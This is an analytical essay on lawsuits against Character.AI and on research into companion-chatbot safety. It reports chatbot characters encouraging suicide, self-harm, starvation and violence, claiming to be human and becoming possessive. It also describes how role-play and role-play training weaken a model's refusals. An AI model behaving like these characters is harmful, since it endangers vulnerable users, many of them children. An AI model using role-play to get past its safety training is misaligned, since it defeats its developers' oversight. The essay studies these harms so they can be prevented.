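3. Creators can't read other people's chats with their characters, so they can't check whether a character is behaving as they intended.
4. Only the company can inspect those chats, retrain the model or filter its replies.
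5. The replies may depart from what the creator asked for, because patterns the model learned in training can outweigh the creator's text.
6. The company is therefore the author of the replies.

The conclusion matters legally because Section 230's protection for other people's content doesn't cover an "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. Garcia's lawyers say the company meets that definition.

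### How well the argument holds up

The context that creators supply can shape a character's lines more than "only" suggests. Suppose marrowfan had written in Beatrix Loam's definition that she tells every visitor he is too stupid to grow anything and should give up. Sam would never see that sentence, and the model would word each insult afresh, but marrowfan's instruction would still have prompted all of them. The company's software also protects the definition from being cut, so the instruction would last through a long chat. Even the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a later complaint against the company, describes a character's next line as a prediction based on its definition and the chat history.

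The claim about greetings is nearly right, but a creator also writes the name and tagline, which people may read before they start a chat. A profile that advertises crisis intervention affects what a distressed person expects from the chat. Users can also rewrite replies, so the model doesn't generate quite everything else that appears under a character's name.

According to the company's help page, creators can't read the chats, which is a good reason not to blame marrowfan if Beatrix turns cruel after three weeks with one lonely user. But it's a poor excuse for someone who designs a character to encourage starvation, because that person knows what the character is for without reading the chats.

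The company's power to change the model is the best-supported part of the argument. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced that it had changed its models for minors to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. Two months later it said it would limit minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed. Neither change required creators to rewrite their characters' definitions. Although a user can regenerate a bad reply in one chat, only the company can make such replies rarer across millions of chats. Its control was probably greatest while Setzer was using the service, because it was training its own models then. It later ran some models that outsiders had trained, though it still chose which ones to run.

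To support the claim that replies depart from creators' wishes, Garcia's lawyers cite tests on characters they made themselves. They add that nobody can guarantee a language model will follow a creator's instructions. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the company has "complete control", because the company can't guarantee what the model will write either. It can change how likely a harmful reply is and block some of the replies the model produces.

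The company's model generates the words, but that doesn't show that the company is the sole author. The probability of a reply depends on both the model's weights and the context, and a change to either could have produced a different reply. When the Daenerys character told Setzer to come home, the context included a famous name, the character's unpublished definition and Setzer's own message. The company was at least partly the author, which may be enough to deny it immunity under the wording of Section 230.

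The argument is stronger as a claim about who could have prevented the harm. Creators couldn't see the chats, and a 14-year-old in love with a character was unlikely to police it, but the company could have acted. Still, being able to prevent harm doesn't by itself make a company responsible for it. A telephone company could cut off any call, and few people blame it for what callers say. Garcia also needed to show that Character.AI had reason to expect this kind of harm.

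### What the founders had reason to expect

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected something like it. The argument from foreseeability doesn't depend on who wrote the characters. A company that lets teenagers invent companions can expect some of them to invent romantic partners and confide in them.

Garcia's lawyers found their best evidence in a research paper on LaMDA, the founders' earlier model at Google. In it, Noam Shazeer, Daniel de Freitas and their co-authors warned that people bring social expectations to humanlike programs "even when explicitly aware that they are not human", and may confide in them when the programs seem to confide first. The first author listed was Romal Thoppilan, who had also written the memo on users who hint at suicide. The paper came out in early 2022, months before Character.AI opened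 to the public.

The warning undermines the company's reliance on its fiction label. If people respond socially to software they know is software, a notice that the character is made up won't stop them, and the founders had put their names to that finding. The warning is general, though, and the quoted passage is about attachment and self-disclosure rather than anything like a child's suicide. Thoppilan's memo is closer to what happened to Setzer, but the public knows about it only from anonymous former employees.

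Shazeer's interviews also help the plaintiffs. On a podcast in January 2023, he predicted that the service would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed", according to the Kentucky Attorney General. It may well have helped many of them, but a company that expects depressed users should also expect some of them to talk about suicide. In the same podcast he compared the work to chemistry "in the days of alchemy", when people tried things to see what would happen.

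The evidence about Google's caution is more mixed. When an interviewer asked in April 2023 why Google had not released LaMDA, Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Kentucky's lawyers allege that he publicly acknowledged Google thought the technology "too dangerous to release", but the interview they quote is milder. Garcia's lawyers allege that Google saw a risk to its brand. A company might hold back a chatbot to avoid embarrassment without expecting it to injure anyone.

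Kentucky's chronology also contains a mistake. The state's lawyers write that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, declared in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and that the founders left "despite that knowledge". The founders had left in November 2021. They could have known about the controversy when they opened Character.AI in September 2022, but not when they resigned. The state makes a stronger point when it alleges that the founders launched their service before finishing the safety work that the LaMDA paper had left for the future.

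Alongside these warnings, the plaintiffs cite features that no creator wrote. Character.AI's chat window looked like an ordinary text conversation and showed three dots while a reply was on its way, as messaging apps do when a person is typing. When the company introduced voices, it recommended ones to suit each character, such as a young woman's voice for a young female character. The company also wrote in its help pages that characters are "good at pretending to be real".

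*Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* treats all of this as deliberate deception, along with characters that stutter, say "Uhm" or insist they are human. The hesitations are weak evidence, since a model trained on human dialogue would produce them without anyone programming them. Customer service chatbots use typing dots too, and most people aren't harmed by them. A character's denial that it is software is more serious, because it contradicts the notice the company relies on. The lawyers contend that the company could have offered useful characters with less pretence.

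### The Texas families

In December 2024 two more families sued, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024). Their children were J.F., a 17-year-old boy, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl. The best-known allegation is that a character told J.F. that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his time online. The families also allege that characters led J.F. to injure himself, blamed his parents for it and persuaded him not to seek help. They allege that both children were exposed to sexual or abusive conversations.

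The families' lawyers say that none of the chats they cite had been edited, which the company's records could confirm. If so, the company can't attribute these chats to editing, as it did with some of Setzer's most explicit messages. Users may still have steered the conversations without editing them, by rejecting several replies before choosing one.

The Texas lawyers repeated Garcia's argument about control. They also allege that the model's training data and design favour "overtly sensational and violent responses", and that the same harms therefore recur across the service. This reasoning is sensible, though limited. If different children, chatting with different characters, receive similar encouragement to harm themselves or others, the model those characters share is an obvious possible cause.

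But lawyers pick the worst chats they can find. With millions of users, even a very rare kind of reply would occur often enough to supply examples for a complaint. To show that the model is prone to replies that favour violence, someone would have to measure how often it produces them and compare that rate with another model's, using the same characters and messages. The families still asked for the service to be taken offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects.

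They also accused Google of aiding and abetting the company, alleging that it knew what the founders planned and gave them substantial help. Garcia had gone further, calling Google a possible "co-creator" that contributed money, staff and technology. Google denies this, and its spokesman said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

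Some of the dates help Google. Its licensing deal with Character.AI came in August 2024, about five months after Setzer died, so it can't have contributed to his death. The two companies announced a partnership in May 2023, when Setzer had been using the service for about a month, but that deal gave Character.AI access to Google's cloud computers, which is very different from designing a character's replies. The allegation that Google was more deeply involved rests partly on what Garcia's lawyers believed without direct knowledge.

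### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders, but not Google, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first case of its kind from a state. Coleman sued under the state's consumer protection and data protection laws, among others, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

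Consumer protection law lets a state avoid part of the dispute over authorship. Coleman can argue that the company misled parents about safety, regardless of who wrote a given character. In early 2024 the company said on its safety page that its product should "never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". That was a promise, and it also described the replies as something the company's product produces, which is close to what Garcia's lawyers were arguing.

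Coleman's lawyers also argue that the company has "full control" over the model's design, training and safety filters, and that a harmful reply therefore originates with the company's system. They allege that the company creates characters itself, to follow market trends or promote a holiday. If so, it could not defend itself by saying that users wrote those characters.

The state also recounts the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025. She had confided in a character called Hero, named after a video game character. According to a *60 Minutes* report that the state cites, she mentioned her intention to end her life 55 times, and the service never notified her parents or sought help for her. The programme quoted the company as saying it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

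If the count is right, a failure to understand hints does not easily explain her case. Software could have searched the chats for plain statements like hers, but Hero's creator could not have seen them. This supports the claim that only the company could have stepped in, whatever the creator had written in Hero's definition.

In the January version of the complaint, the state blacked out most of its example conversations about self-harm. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. Horwitz reports that the examples date from 2025, after the company had announced its new protections. One character insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and recommended starving. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The state alleges that at least some of the users in such chats were children, but the filing doesn't give everyone's age.

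The circumstances of these chats are unclear. Graphika found characters that users had built to bully people about eating, so the starvation advice might have come from one of them. If so, its creator would share the blame, but that wouldn't explain why the reply reached the user. Either the output filter that the company described to Australia's regulator missed the encouragement to self-harm, or it wasn't yet in use when that chat took place.

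The unredacted filing also addresses what the company knew. In March 2025 a user emailed its help centre to report that a character had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automatic reply promising to look into it, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. Coleman's lawyers allege more broadly that the company had data, unavailable to outsiders, on the risks to vulnerable users and did not share it.

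The email shows that the company received at least one specific warning. It doesn't show whether anyone read it or how many similar warnings arrived. Horwitz's examples are chats and a customer's complaint, which are weaker evidence of internal knowledge than an employee memo about the danger would be. Still, the company would have trouble claiming it didn't know what was in the chats, since it alone can read them.

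Character.AI did not immediately comment on the unredacted filing, but it has said that it prioritises its users' safety. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that he tried to get similar replies from the service and failed. That is consistent with the company's claim to have improved, but it doesn't establish what happened in 2025. Oberoi doesn't say how many characters he tried, and by the time he tried them the company had added crisis tools and restricted open-ended chats for minors.

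Those improvements may not last. After the company filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, and warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

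## How much the character's definition decides and how much the model does

Garcia's lawyers say the company's model produces what characters say, while the company points to the people who write and steer the characters. A researcher could test these claims by running several definitions on one model, then one definition on several models, using the same user messages each time. Creators would look more responsible if harmful replies depended mostly on the definition, and the company would if they depended mostly on the model.

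Character.AI could test both influences on its own servers by varying the character's definition and the model separately. Outsiders can write new characters and chat with existing ones, but they can't put a different model behind a character. The published evidence is therefore piecemeal, with some from Character.AI and some from other services or models that researchers ran themselves.

### An invented example

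Suppose marrowfan writes two definitions for Beatrix Loam. In the neutral one, she is short-tempered but wants people's vegetables to live. The harmful one tells her to convince all visitors that they are worthless. A researcher runs both definitions on the platform's ordinary model and on a guarded model, which its developer has trained further to avoid harm. The researcher sends each combination the same messages from lonely, discouraged gardeners and counts the harmful replies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

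| | Harmful definition | Neutral definition | Effect of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Guarded model | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| Effect of the model | 32 points | 28 points | |

The harmful definition adds 10 percentage points on the platform model and 6 on the guarded one. Using the platform model instead of the guarded one adds 32 points if the definition is harmful and 28 if it is neutral. Both comparisons differ by 4 points (10 − 6 and 32 − 28). This difference is called the interaction, and here it is the extra harm that appears only when a harmful definition is combined with the platform model.

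The interaction makes the blame harder to divide. The safest combination of definition and model produces harmful replies 2% of the time and the worst 40%, a difference of 38 percentage points. If the researcher starts from the safest combination and changes the definition first, the definition accounts for 6 points and the model for 32. If the model changes first, it accounts for 28 and the definition for 10. Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average them, which gives the definition (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and the model (28 + 32) / 2 = 30. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. With two causes, the method splits the interaction equally between them.

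In this example the model matters almost four times as much as the definition. Other numbers would reverse that verdict.

| | Harmful definition, platform model | Neutral definition, platform model | Harmful definition, guarded model | Neutral definition, guarded model | Definition's share | Model's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model matters more | 40% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 8 | 30 | 4 |
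| Definition matters more | 40% | 5% | 30% | 2% | 31.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Harm needs both | 40% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 19 | 19 | 36 |

In the middle row, the harmful definition causes most of the harm on either model, and marrowfan seems mostly to blame. In the bottom row, either side could have prevented nearly all of the harm by acting alone, so the equal shares are misleading in suggesting that each side caused half of it.

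The comparison also depends on whether it uses ratios or percentage points. In the original example, the harmful definition raises the rate of harmful replies from 2% to 8% on the guarded model, but by only a third on the platform model. A lawyer for the company could truthfully say that a bad definition makes a well-guarded model four times as harmful. A lawyer for a family could reply that, with the harmful definition, changing the model would cut the rate from 40% to 8%, preventing 32 harmful replies in every 100. The second figure is more useful for working out how many people would be spared.

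Small tests can also mislead, because a model's replies are partly random. With 100 replies for each combination, the gap between 40% and 30% could easily be due to chance. Even with 1,000 replies each, the 4-point interaction would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true interaction might be zero.

### Keeping the model and changing the character

Garcia's lawyers made three characters, Beth Dutton, Maggie Lawson and Clean Talker, and wrote limits on how each should behave. They reported in the complaint that the characters broke those limits.

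If the report is accurate, a creator can ask for a well-behaved character and not get one. That is evidence against any claim that a character does only what its creator writes. It would also be a good defence for someone like marrowfan, who may have done everything the form allows.

Three characters are far too few to show how often this happens. Almost any written limit will eventually fail if someone keeps chatting, and lawyers preparing a lawsuit have a strong incentive to publish the failures. Three failures would be alarming if there were only three attempts, and much less so if there were sixty.

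*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) studied two widely used Character.AI companions with no obviously harmful purpose, Boyfriend and Arranged Girlfriend. The researchers avoided Character.AI characters such as Toxic Girlfriend and Alice the Bully because they would have inflated the results.

They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, play nine users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an "incel", a man who resents women for rejecting him. After some small talk, each simulated user led the chat into difficult situations, such as hiding an eating disorder from family or preferring to be alone. A second program checked that every message suited the user and the situation before sending it. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each reply was harmful,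 given the message it answered.

Of 1,586 replies from characters, 35.7% were harmful. Much of this harm came from supportive replies. When a simulated user announced a dangerous plan and the character answered with encouragement or sympathy, the answer was harmful 60.3% of the time. Juneja and Lomidze found the same pattern on Replika, a competing companion app, which told a depressed user who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

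This is stronger evidence that harm doesn't require a cruel character than the lawyers' tests are. The researchers designed the situations to be risky, so the results don't measure how often ordinary chats go wrong. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, and its accuracy on Character.AI could differ.

Calling these two characters "neutral" is also generous. Their creators presumably wanted a romantic partner, and a definition written for that purpose might encourage a character to agree with everything. The researchers didn't vary the definitions, so they couldn't measure how much a different one would have helped. Of the four combinations in the invented example, they tested only a neutral definition on the platform model.

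In a rough comparison using the same simulated users and situations, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, less than half Character.AI's rate. The researchers had set up their Replika accounts as boyfriends and girlfriends, so the roles were similar. But the services used different models, filters and companion descriptions, and any of these could explain the gap.

A much larger study, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 200 characters on each of 16 services, including Character.AI. Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They asked each character 50 questions from a standard set of 5,000 meant to draw out harmful answers, such as advice on fraud or support for false beliefs. They started a new chat for every question and used software to judge the answers.

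On each of the 16 services, characters differed in safety by more than chance would explain. Characters on the same service usually share a model, so much of the difference probably comes from what their creators wrote. This inference is slightly weaker for Character.AI, which was running several models in 2025, so two of its characters might not have shared one.

To see which traits went with unsafe answers, Wei and colleagues had a language model label each character from its profile. They then compared each character's rate of unsafe answers with the average for its service.

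| Type of character | Unsafe answers compared with the service's average |
|---|---|
| Villains, members of criminal groups | More than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| Enemy of the user | About 8 points higher |
| Lover of the user | About 7 points higher |
| Friend of the user | About 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |

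Anyone would expect some of this from a villain, and a story with only humble and diplomatic characters would be dull. But many of the questions were requests for help with real crimes, and advice on fraud is just as useful to a fraudster when it comes from a pirate character.

These differences are correlations. Someone who writes a sadistic character may also write a longer definition or tell the model to ignore its rules, and the researchers couldn't see most of the full definitions. Still, the gap of more than 20 points between cruel and humble characters strongly suggests that creators affect more than the style of what the model says.

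On eight services, including Character.AI, popular characters gave unsafe answers significantly more often than randomly chosen ones. Wei and colleagues took the popular Character.AI characters from a list on the site, so the company was prominently displaying characters that were less safe on average. The company might have been able to predict this, because the researchers trained software that could identify the least safe characters fairly well. The software used traits like those in the table, along with popularity and adult content settings, though the researchers made its task easier by leaving out borderline cases.

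### Keeping the character and changing the model

Wei and colleagues also put their questions to ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models gave unsafe answers 17.7% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% for the 16 character services. Character.AI was the third safest of the character services but less safe than every general-purpose model.

The 47-point gap combines the effect of the services' models with the effect of having a character at all, because the researchers asked the general-purpose models directly, without giving them a character to play. Role-play is a well-known way to get around a model's safety training, and GPT-4o might have done much worse if it had been playing a sadistic baron.

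In *CompanionSafe* (October 2026), Liao, Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They used GPT-4o to write 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion suited to that user and a situation likely to test the companion's limits. Ten models then played the same companions. The models received the companion's description and the chat so far, with nothing to indicate which harm the researchers were looking for.

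With the same characters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 3.80% of chats on average and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 43.18%, more than eleven times as often. The average rate across all ten models rose as the chats got longer, from 9.80% after one turn to 28.14% after seven.

This is the best evidence for the families' general argument that whoever chooses the model has a great deal of control. It doesn't show that Character.AI could have reached 3.80% while Setzer was using it, since GPT-5.6 Luna came out in 2026. A model's age isn't the whole explanation, though, because ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite also came out in 2026 and behaved unsafely in 40.63% of chats.

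The comparison shows little about how much definitions matter, because every companion was meant to suit its user and the researchers didn't rewrite any as villains to see what would change. They also didn't test the models behind Character.AI, so where it falls in the range is unknown.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model tested, produced almost nothing unsafe in several of the usual categories of harmful content, but it failed in 27% of the chats that tested for infidelity. A developer can train a model not to give dangerous instructions and still leave it poor at handling relationships.

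A company can also keep its model and filter the replies. Liao and colleagues gave their list of harms to Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta. Their figures imply that it caught about 82 of 528 unsafe replies. After they trained it further on failures from their own tests, it caught about 390, but it also wrongly flagged about 89 of 329 safe replies. That error rate would annoy users of an ordinary service, though the safe replies in the test were unusually hard to classify because they came from just before a chat went wrong.

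The result suggests that an ordinary filter might miss a possessive or manipulative reply because the reply may contain no word that would look dangerous outside the conversation.

### Training a model to play a part

Role-play training can itself make a model less safe. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained 95 copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.46% of harmful requests in a standard test, while the trained copies refused 74.78% on average.

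The average covers large differences between characters. The copy that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of the requests, while the copy that played Queen Catherine refused 94.0%. The researchers trained both the same way, so the training alone doesn't explain the harm. This looks more like the bottom row of the invented table, where the harm depends on the combination.

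Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions without any training. On a different set of harmful requests, the original model refused 91.40%. When they added instructions that gave it a role and told it to be unsafe, it refused 63.30%. Role-play training without such instructions reduced refusals to 69.31%, averaged over ten characters, so the plainly harmful instructions had a slightly larger effect than the training. This helps the company's case against creators who set out to make harmful characters, such as the anorexia coaches that Graphika found.

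A company can evidently train a model to play characters well without giving up so much safety. The researchers developed a training method that identifies the riskiest examples for each character and discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour on them. With this method, refusals on the first test averaged 92.50% for the ten characters, compared with 76.40% after ordinary role-play training, and the quality of the role-play didn't suffer.

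Character.AI doesn't train a separate model for each character, so Freddy Krueger's result can't be applied to it directly. But its shared model did learn from role-play. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) says the company had described a "closed-loop strategy" of training a model, using it for chats and putting the data from those chats back into training. Some of the model's behaviour may therefore come from what earlier users wrote and enjoyed, although the company chose to train on those chats.

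### When the company changes the system

Character.AI has run the same characters on different models over the years. After the Google deal, it brought in outside models, including open-source ones such as Meta's Llama, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A character written in 2023 could easily have been running on a different model by 2025. If the company still has both models, it could send the same messages to the character on each and compare the replies.

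Users believed they had noticed such a change in June 2024. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* describes complaints on Reddit that many characters had become curt, repetitive or less clever within days. One user chatted with several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate*. She told the reporter that the versions used to have distinct personalities, but had all seemed "interchangeable" since around 22 June. Another complained that a character based on Juri Han, from the *Street Fighter* games, would no longer fight.

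Different people had written these characters, and it is unlikely that they all rewrote their definitions in the same week. If the characters did change together, the cause was probably something they shared, such as the model, the filters or the software that assembles the context. The Astarion user's account also suggests that the company's system affects how much a definition matters, because the same definitions that had once produced several different vampires now produced more or less the same one.

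The evidence is weak, however, because people who notice no change don't post about it, and once a few users have complained, others start looking for faults. Nobody had measured how the characters behaved beforehand. The Astarion user also thought the characters could remember only the last message or two, so the model might have been the same but given less of the chat.

The company told 404 Media that it hadn't made "any major changes", but that it was always testing small adjustments and some users might have encountered a test version. Companies usually run such tests by giving some users the new version and others the old one, then comparing the two groups. That is very close to the experiment of keeping the definitions and changing the model. If some users did encounter a test version, the company may have had much better evidence than the complaints.

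### What the model already knows about a famous character

When a character has a famous name, some of what it says comes from what the model learned about that name in its general training, rather than from the definition or any special training in role-play. For Daenerys Targaryen, the training text probably included plot summaries, reviews, arguments between fans and a good deal of fan fiction, much of it romantic. Training adjusted the model's weights to reflect how sentences about her tend to continue, so having her name in the context makes similar sentences more likely.

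This third source of behaviour is difficult to assign to either side. George R. R. Martin invented Daenerys, screenwriters adapted her and thousands of fans wrote their own versions. The person who made the character only chose the name, and the company only chose the training text, perhaps without thinking about her. Her name would have little effect on a model trained on no text about her, and training on such text would rarely matter if nobody mentioned her. In the terms of the invented example, her influence comes almost entirely from the interaction between the two. Splitting it in half would be an arithmetic convention and wouldn't show who was at fault.

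Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of how much a character's fame matters, in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles in the same format for 109 characters from well-known films and series and 102 invented ones. Five models played the characters in interviews and in scenes with other characters, and GPT-4o scored the performances. Fame made little difference. Interview scores were typically about 4.5, and the averages for known and invented characters never differed by more than 0.07. In the scenes, the invented characters scored slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

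That doesn't rule out fan fiction as an important influence, because the profiles were very thorough. They averaged around 600 words and covered everything from a character's goals to relationships, so a model would hardly need to have been trained on text about the character. Jun and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for sparser profiles, and some Character.AI characters may have little more than a famous name. The researchers also measured how well the models acted, not whether famous characters are more likely to harm anyone.

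Morality made a much bigger difference than fame. All five models played immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones in both kinds of test. To find out why, the researchers compared one model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give replies that people prefer. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 points to 7.63. This kind of training apparently makes a model follow a villain's profile less closely, which is frustrating for a novelist but could protect a vulnerable user.

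The departures from creators' wishes that Garcia's lawyers complained about can therefore also make a character safer, as when a creator asks for a cruel character and gets a milder one.

Beth Dutton, a character in the lawyers' own tests, shares her name with a ferocious character in the television series *Yellowstone*. If the model had learned about the *Yellowstone* character, it might have followed what it learned instead of the limits the lawyers wrote, and an original character with the same limits might have kept to them. The lawyers' Clean Talker character is better evidence because the model had no famous person of that name to imitate.

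The same uncertainty affects the Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful to her. The creator may have written jealousy into the definition, the model may have associated jealousy with Daenerys, or the model may have produced jealous lines for any romantic partner. If the company still has the definition and the model, it could test these explanations by running the original definition under her name, the same definition under an invented queen's name, and her name with no definition, then counting how often the character asks for loyalty in each version. If the invented queen asked as often as Daenerys did with the same definition, the stories about Daenerys would matter much less than the definition or the model's general tendencies in romantic roleplay. A fourth version, with an invented queen in a bare romantic scene and no definition, would help tell those two apart.

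## What memory and a long conversation add

Most of the tests of definitions and models used short chats, but Setzer chatted with Daenerys for months. In a chat that long, the replies also depend on what the user and the character have already written, and on how much of it the company's software keeps.

### How a character seems to remember

A character's apparent memory is text that the software puts back into the context for each reply. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes AI memory in general as a system designed to read selected notes.

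The largest set of notes is the chat itself. The chipmaker AMD explains in a guide to running language models that the text given to the model grows by one message and one reply each turn. Beatrix Loam can ask about Sam's sister fifty messages after Sam mentioned her because that message is still in the text. Once the chat outgrows the context, the software cuts the oldest messages, and the mention of the sister may be lost. Sam's fear of slugs is in her user persona, which the software adds separately.

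The company later gave users more ways to preserve details. Subscribers got pinned memories, which are messages the user selects, and auto-memories, which software selects. In May 2025 everyone got chat memories, a field for facts about the user's persona or the character, as Wang (2025) reported in *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*. The field holds 400 characters of text, according to the Robo Rhythms blog post *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*, which also quotes a subscriber who found auto-memories nearly useless.

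Character.AI added a larger set of memory tools in May 2026. Kim (2026), in *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*, describes Story Memory, which keeps messages the user pins, and Facts, which automatically records a character's quirks, relationships and history. Users can correct the entries in Facts. A third tool shows what is taking up the memory.

| Feature | What it adds to the context | When it arrived | Available to Setzer? |
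|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | As much of the current chat as fits | Part of the basic service | Yes |
| User persona | The identity the user has adopted | By the time of Setzer's chats | Yes |
| Pinned memories | Messages the user selects | Before May 2025 | Unclear |
| Auto-memories | Details that software selects | Before May 2025 | Unclear |
| Chat memories | A short note the user writes | May 2025 | No |
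| Story Memory and Facts | Pinned messages; details that software records | May 2026 | No |

Setzer began paying for a subscription in late 2023, so he could have used pinned memories if they existed by then. His attachment to Daenerys formed without the later tools.

### Caching and training

Caching, which can sound like memory, is a way to save work. A model performs calculations on every token in the context, and most of those tokens were there for the previous reply too. Character.AI stores the results between turns so that the model only has to process what is new. If the company deleted them, Beatrix would reply more slowly but otherwise behave the same. Caching affects what a character says only when it goes wrong, as it did when a bug hid users' messages from the model.

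Training on chats changes the model's weights, so it can affect everyone who uses the model. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, quotes a clause in Character.AI's privacy policy that lets the company use personal data to train its models. It dates the policy to August 2025. If the company trained on Sam's chats, the training might slightly change how a pirate character talks to a stranger in another country, but it would be a poor way to make Beatrix remember Sam's sister.

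Most users have little say in this. An automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) found no universal opt-out in the policy that took effect in July 2026. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, the company offers an opt-out setting only to users in the UK and the European Economic Area.

Those policies came after Setzer's death. For the earlier period, the main evidence is the company's description of a "closed-loop strategy", which Garcia's lawyers quoted. Such a loop could affect users' attachment, because if they give affectionate replies more stars and the company trains on the ratings, the next model may be more affectionate with everybody. That risk is plausible, but only the company's training records could show whether it happened.

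### How one line becomes part of the next reply

Suppose Sam rewrites Beatrix's reply about overwatering as "Oh, you poor thing", then types that she has had a rotten week. The model's input now contains a definition of a short-tempered gardener and, much nearer the end, a tender line from her. The model replies, "Sit down by the shed, love, and leave the beans to me."

Sam doesn't edit that one. She compliments Beatrix on always knowing what to say. The context now holds two tender lines and a compliment, and the model writes, "I've grown fond of you, you know," which would have been a very unlikely reply an hour earlier.

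The model wrote everything except Sam's four tender words. Marrowfan wrote none of it and will never read it. The chat could have gone the same way without Sam's edit if the model had produced one gentle reply by chance and Sam had kept it. Setzer's edits could have worked in the same way as Sam's. The process can make a character ruder as easily as fonder, and a user may stop it by changing the subject.

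As the chat grows, the creator's share of the text shrinks. Suppose marrowfan's fields come to 400 words, the company's instructions to 100 and Sam's persona to 20, while Sam's messages average 15 words and Beatrix's 45. These word counts are invented, but the company reported in 2024 that the average chat history was 180 messages.

| Earlier messages in the context | Written by marrowfan | Written by company staff | Written by Sam | Written by the model |
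|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| 180 | 7% | 2% | 23% | 68% |
| 600 | 2% | 1% | 24% | 73% |

The number of words is only a rough guide to influence. A one-sentence instruction in the definition to make Beatrix cruel could matter more than a thousand words about beans. The model also wrote its early replies to suit the definition, so those replies still carry some of marrowfan's influence, even though marrowfan didn't write them.

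### Who wrote the fonder Beatrix

Marrowfan has the weakest claim to be the author of the Beatrix who calls Sam "love", because Marrowfan asked for a quite different character. The creator may even have deleted their account by then. Terms.Law notes that the company reserves the right to keep a public character running after that happens.

Sam has a better claim, because she made the edit and chose which replies to keep. But she didn't plan the result, and she wrote less than a quarter of the text. The model wrote most of it, using weights that the company controls.

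The company also designed the system that feeds earlier messages back to the model, but that alone is a weak reason to blame it, since every chatbot needs earlier messages as input to hold a conversation. Some of its narrower choices are easier to criticise. The system drops the oldest messages first, so a user's early mention of suicide can disappear from the context while recent romantic messages remain. Facts stores a character's relationships and quirks, but Kim describes no equivalent for signs that a user is in danger. The company can keep a character's backstory in the context for months, so it could keep a warning there too.

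The company can also change a long-running character without altering its chat history. 404 Media reported that in 2026 the company removed several models that users liked and replaced them with a set called PipSqueak 2. A character with a year of chat history would then get its replies from a model that had written none of the earlier ones.

Sam and the company seem to have made Beatrix fonder together. Nobody needs to work out how much each contributed if she is a kind gardener, but if the user is 14 and the character has become possessive, the company's greater power to step in matters more than their shares of the work.

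### Personas that fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that a model playing a villain refused more dangerous requests after a hundred exchanges than at the start. We would expect fewer refusals if long chats made a model follow a persona's traits at the expense of its default safe behaviour, which could be called persona capture.

The researchers gave eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000, to seven models. The models were two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation had 102 rounds of one question and one reply, and each model's longest conversation ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. Half of the conversations were interviews in which the characters were asked about themselves, and the other half used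 real people's requests for things like recipes and travel plans.

The researchers then cut every conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and added test questions to each version. This let them compare a model's answers to the same question with no prior conversation and after 102 rounds.

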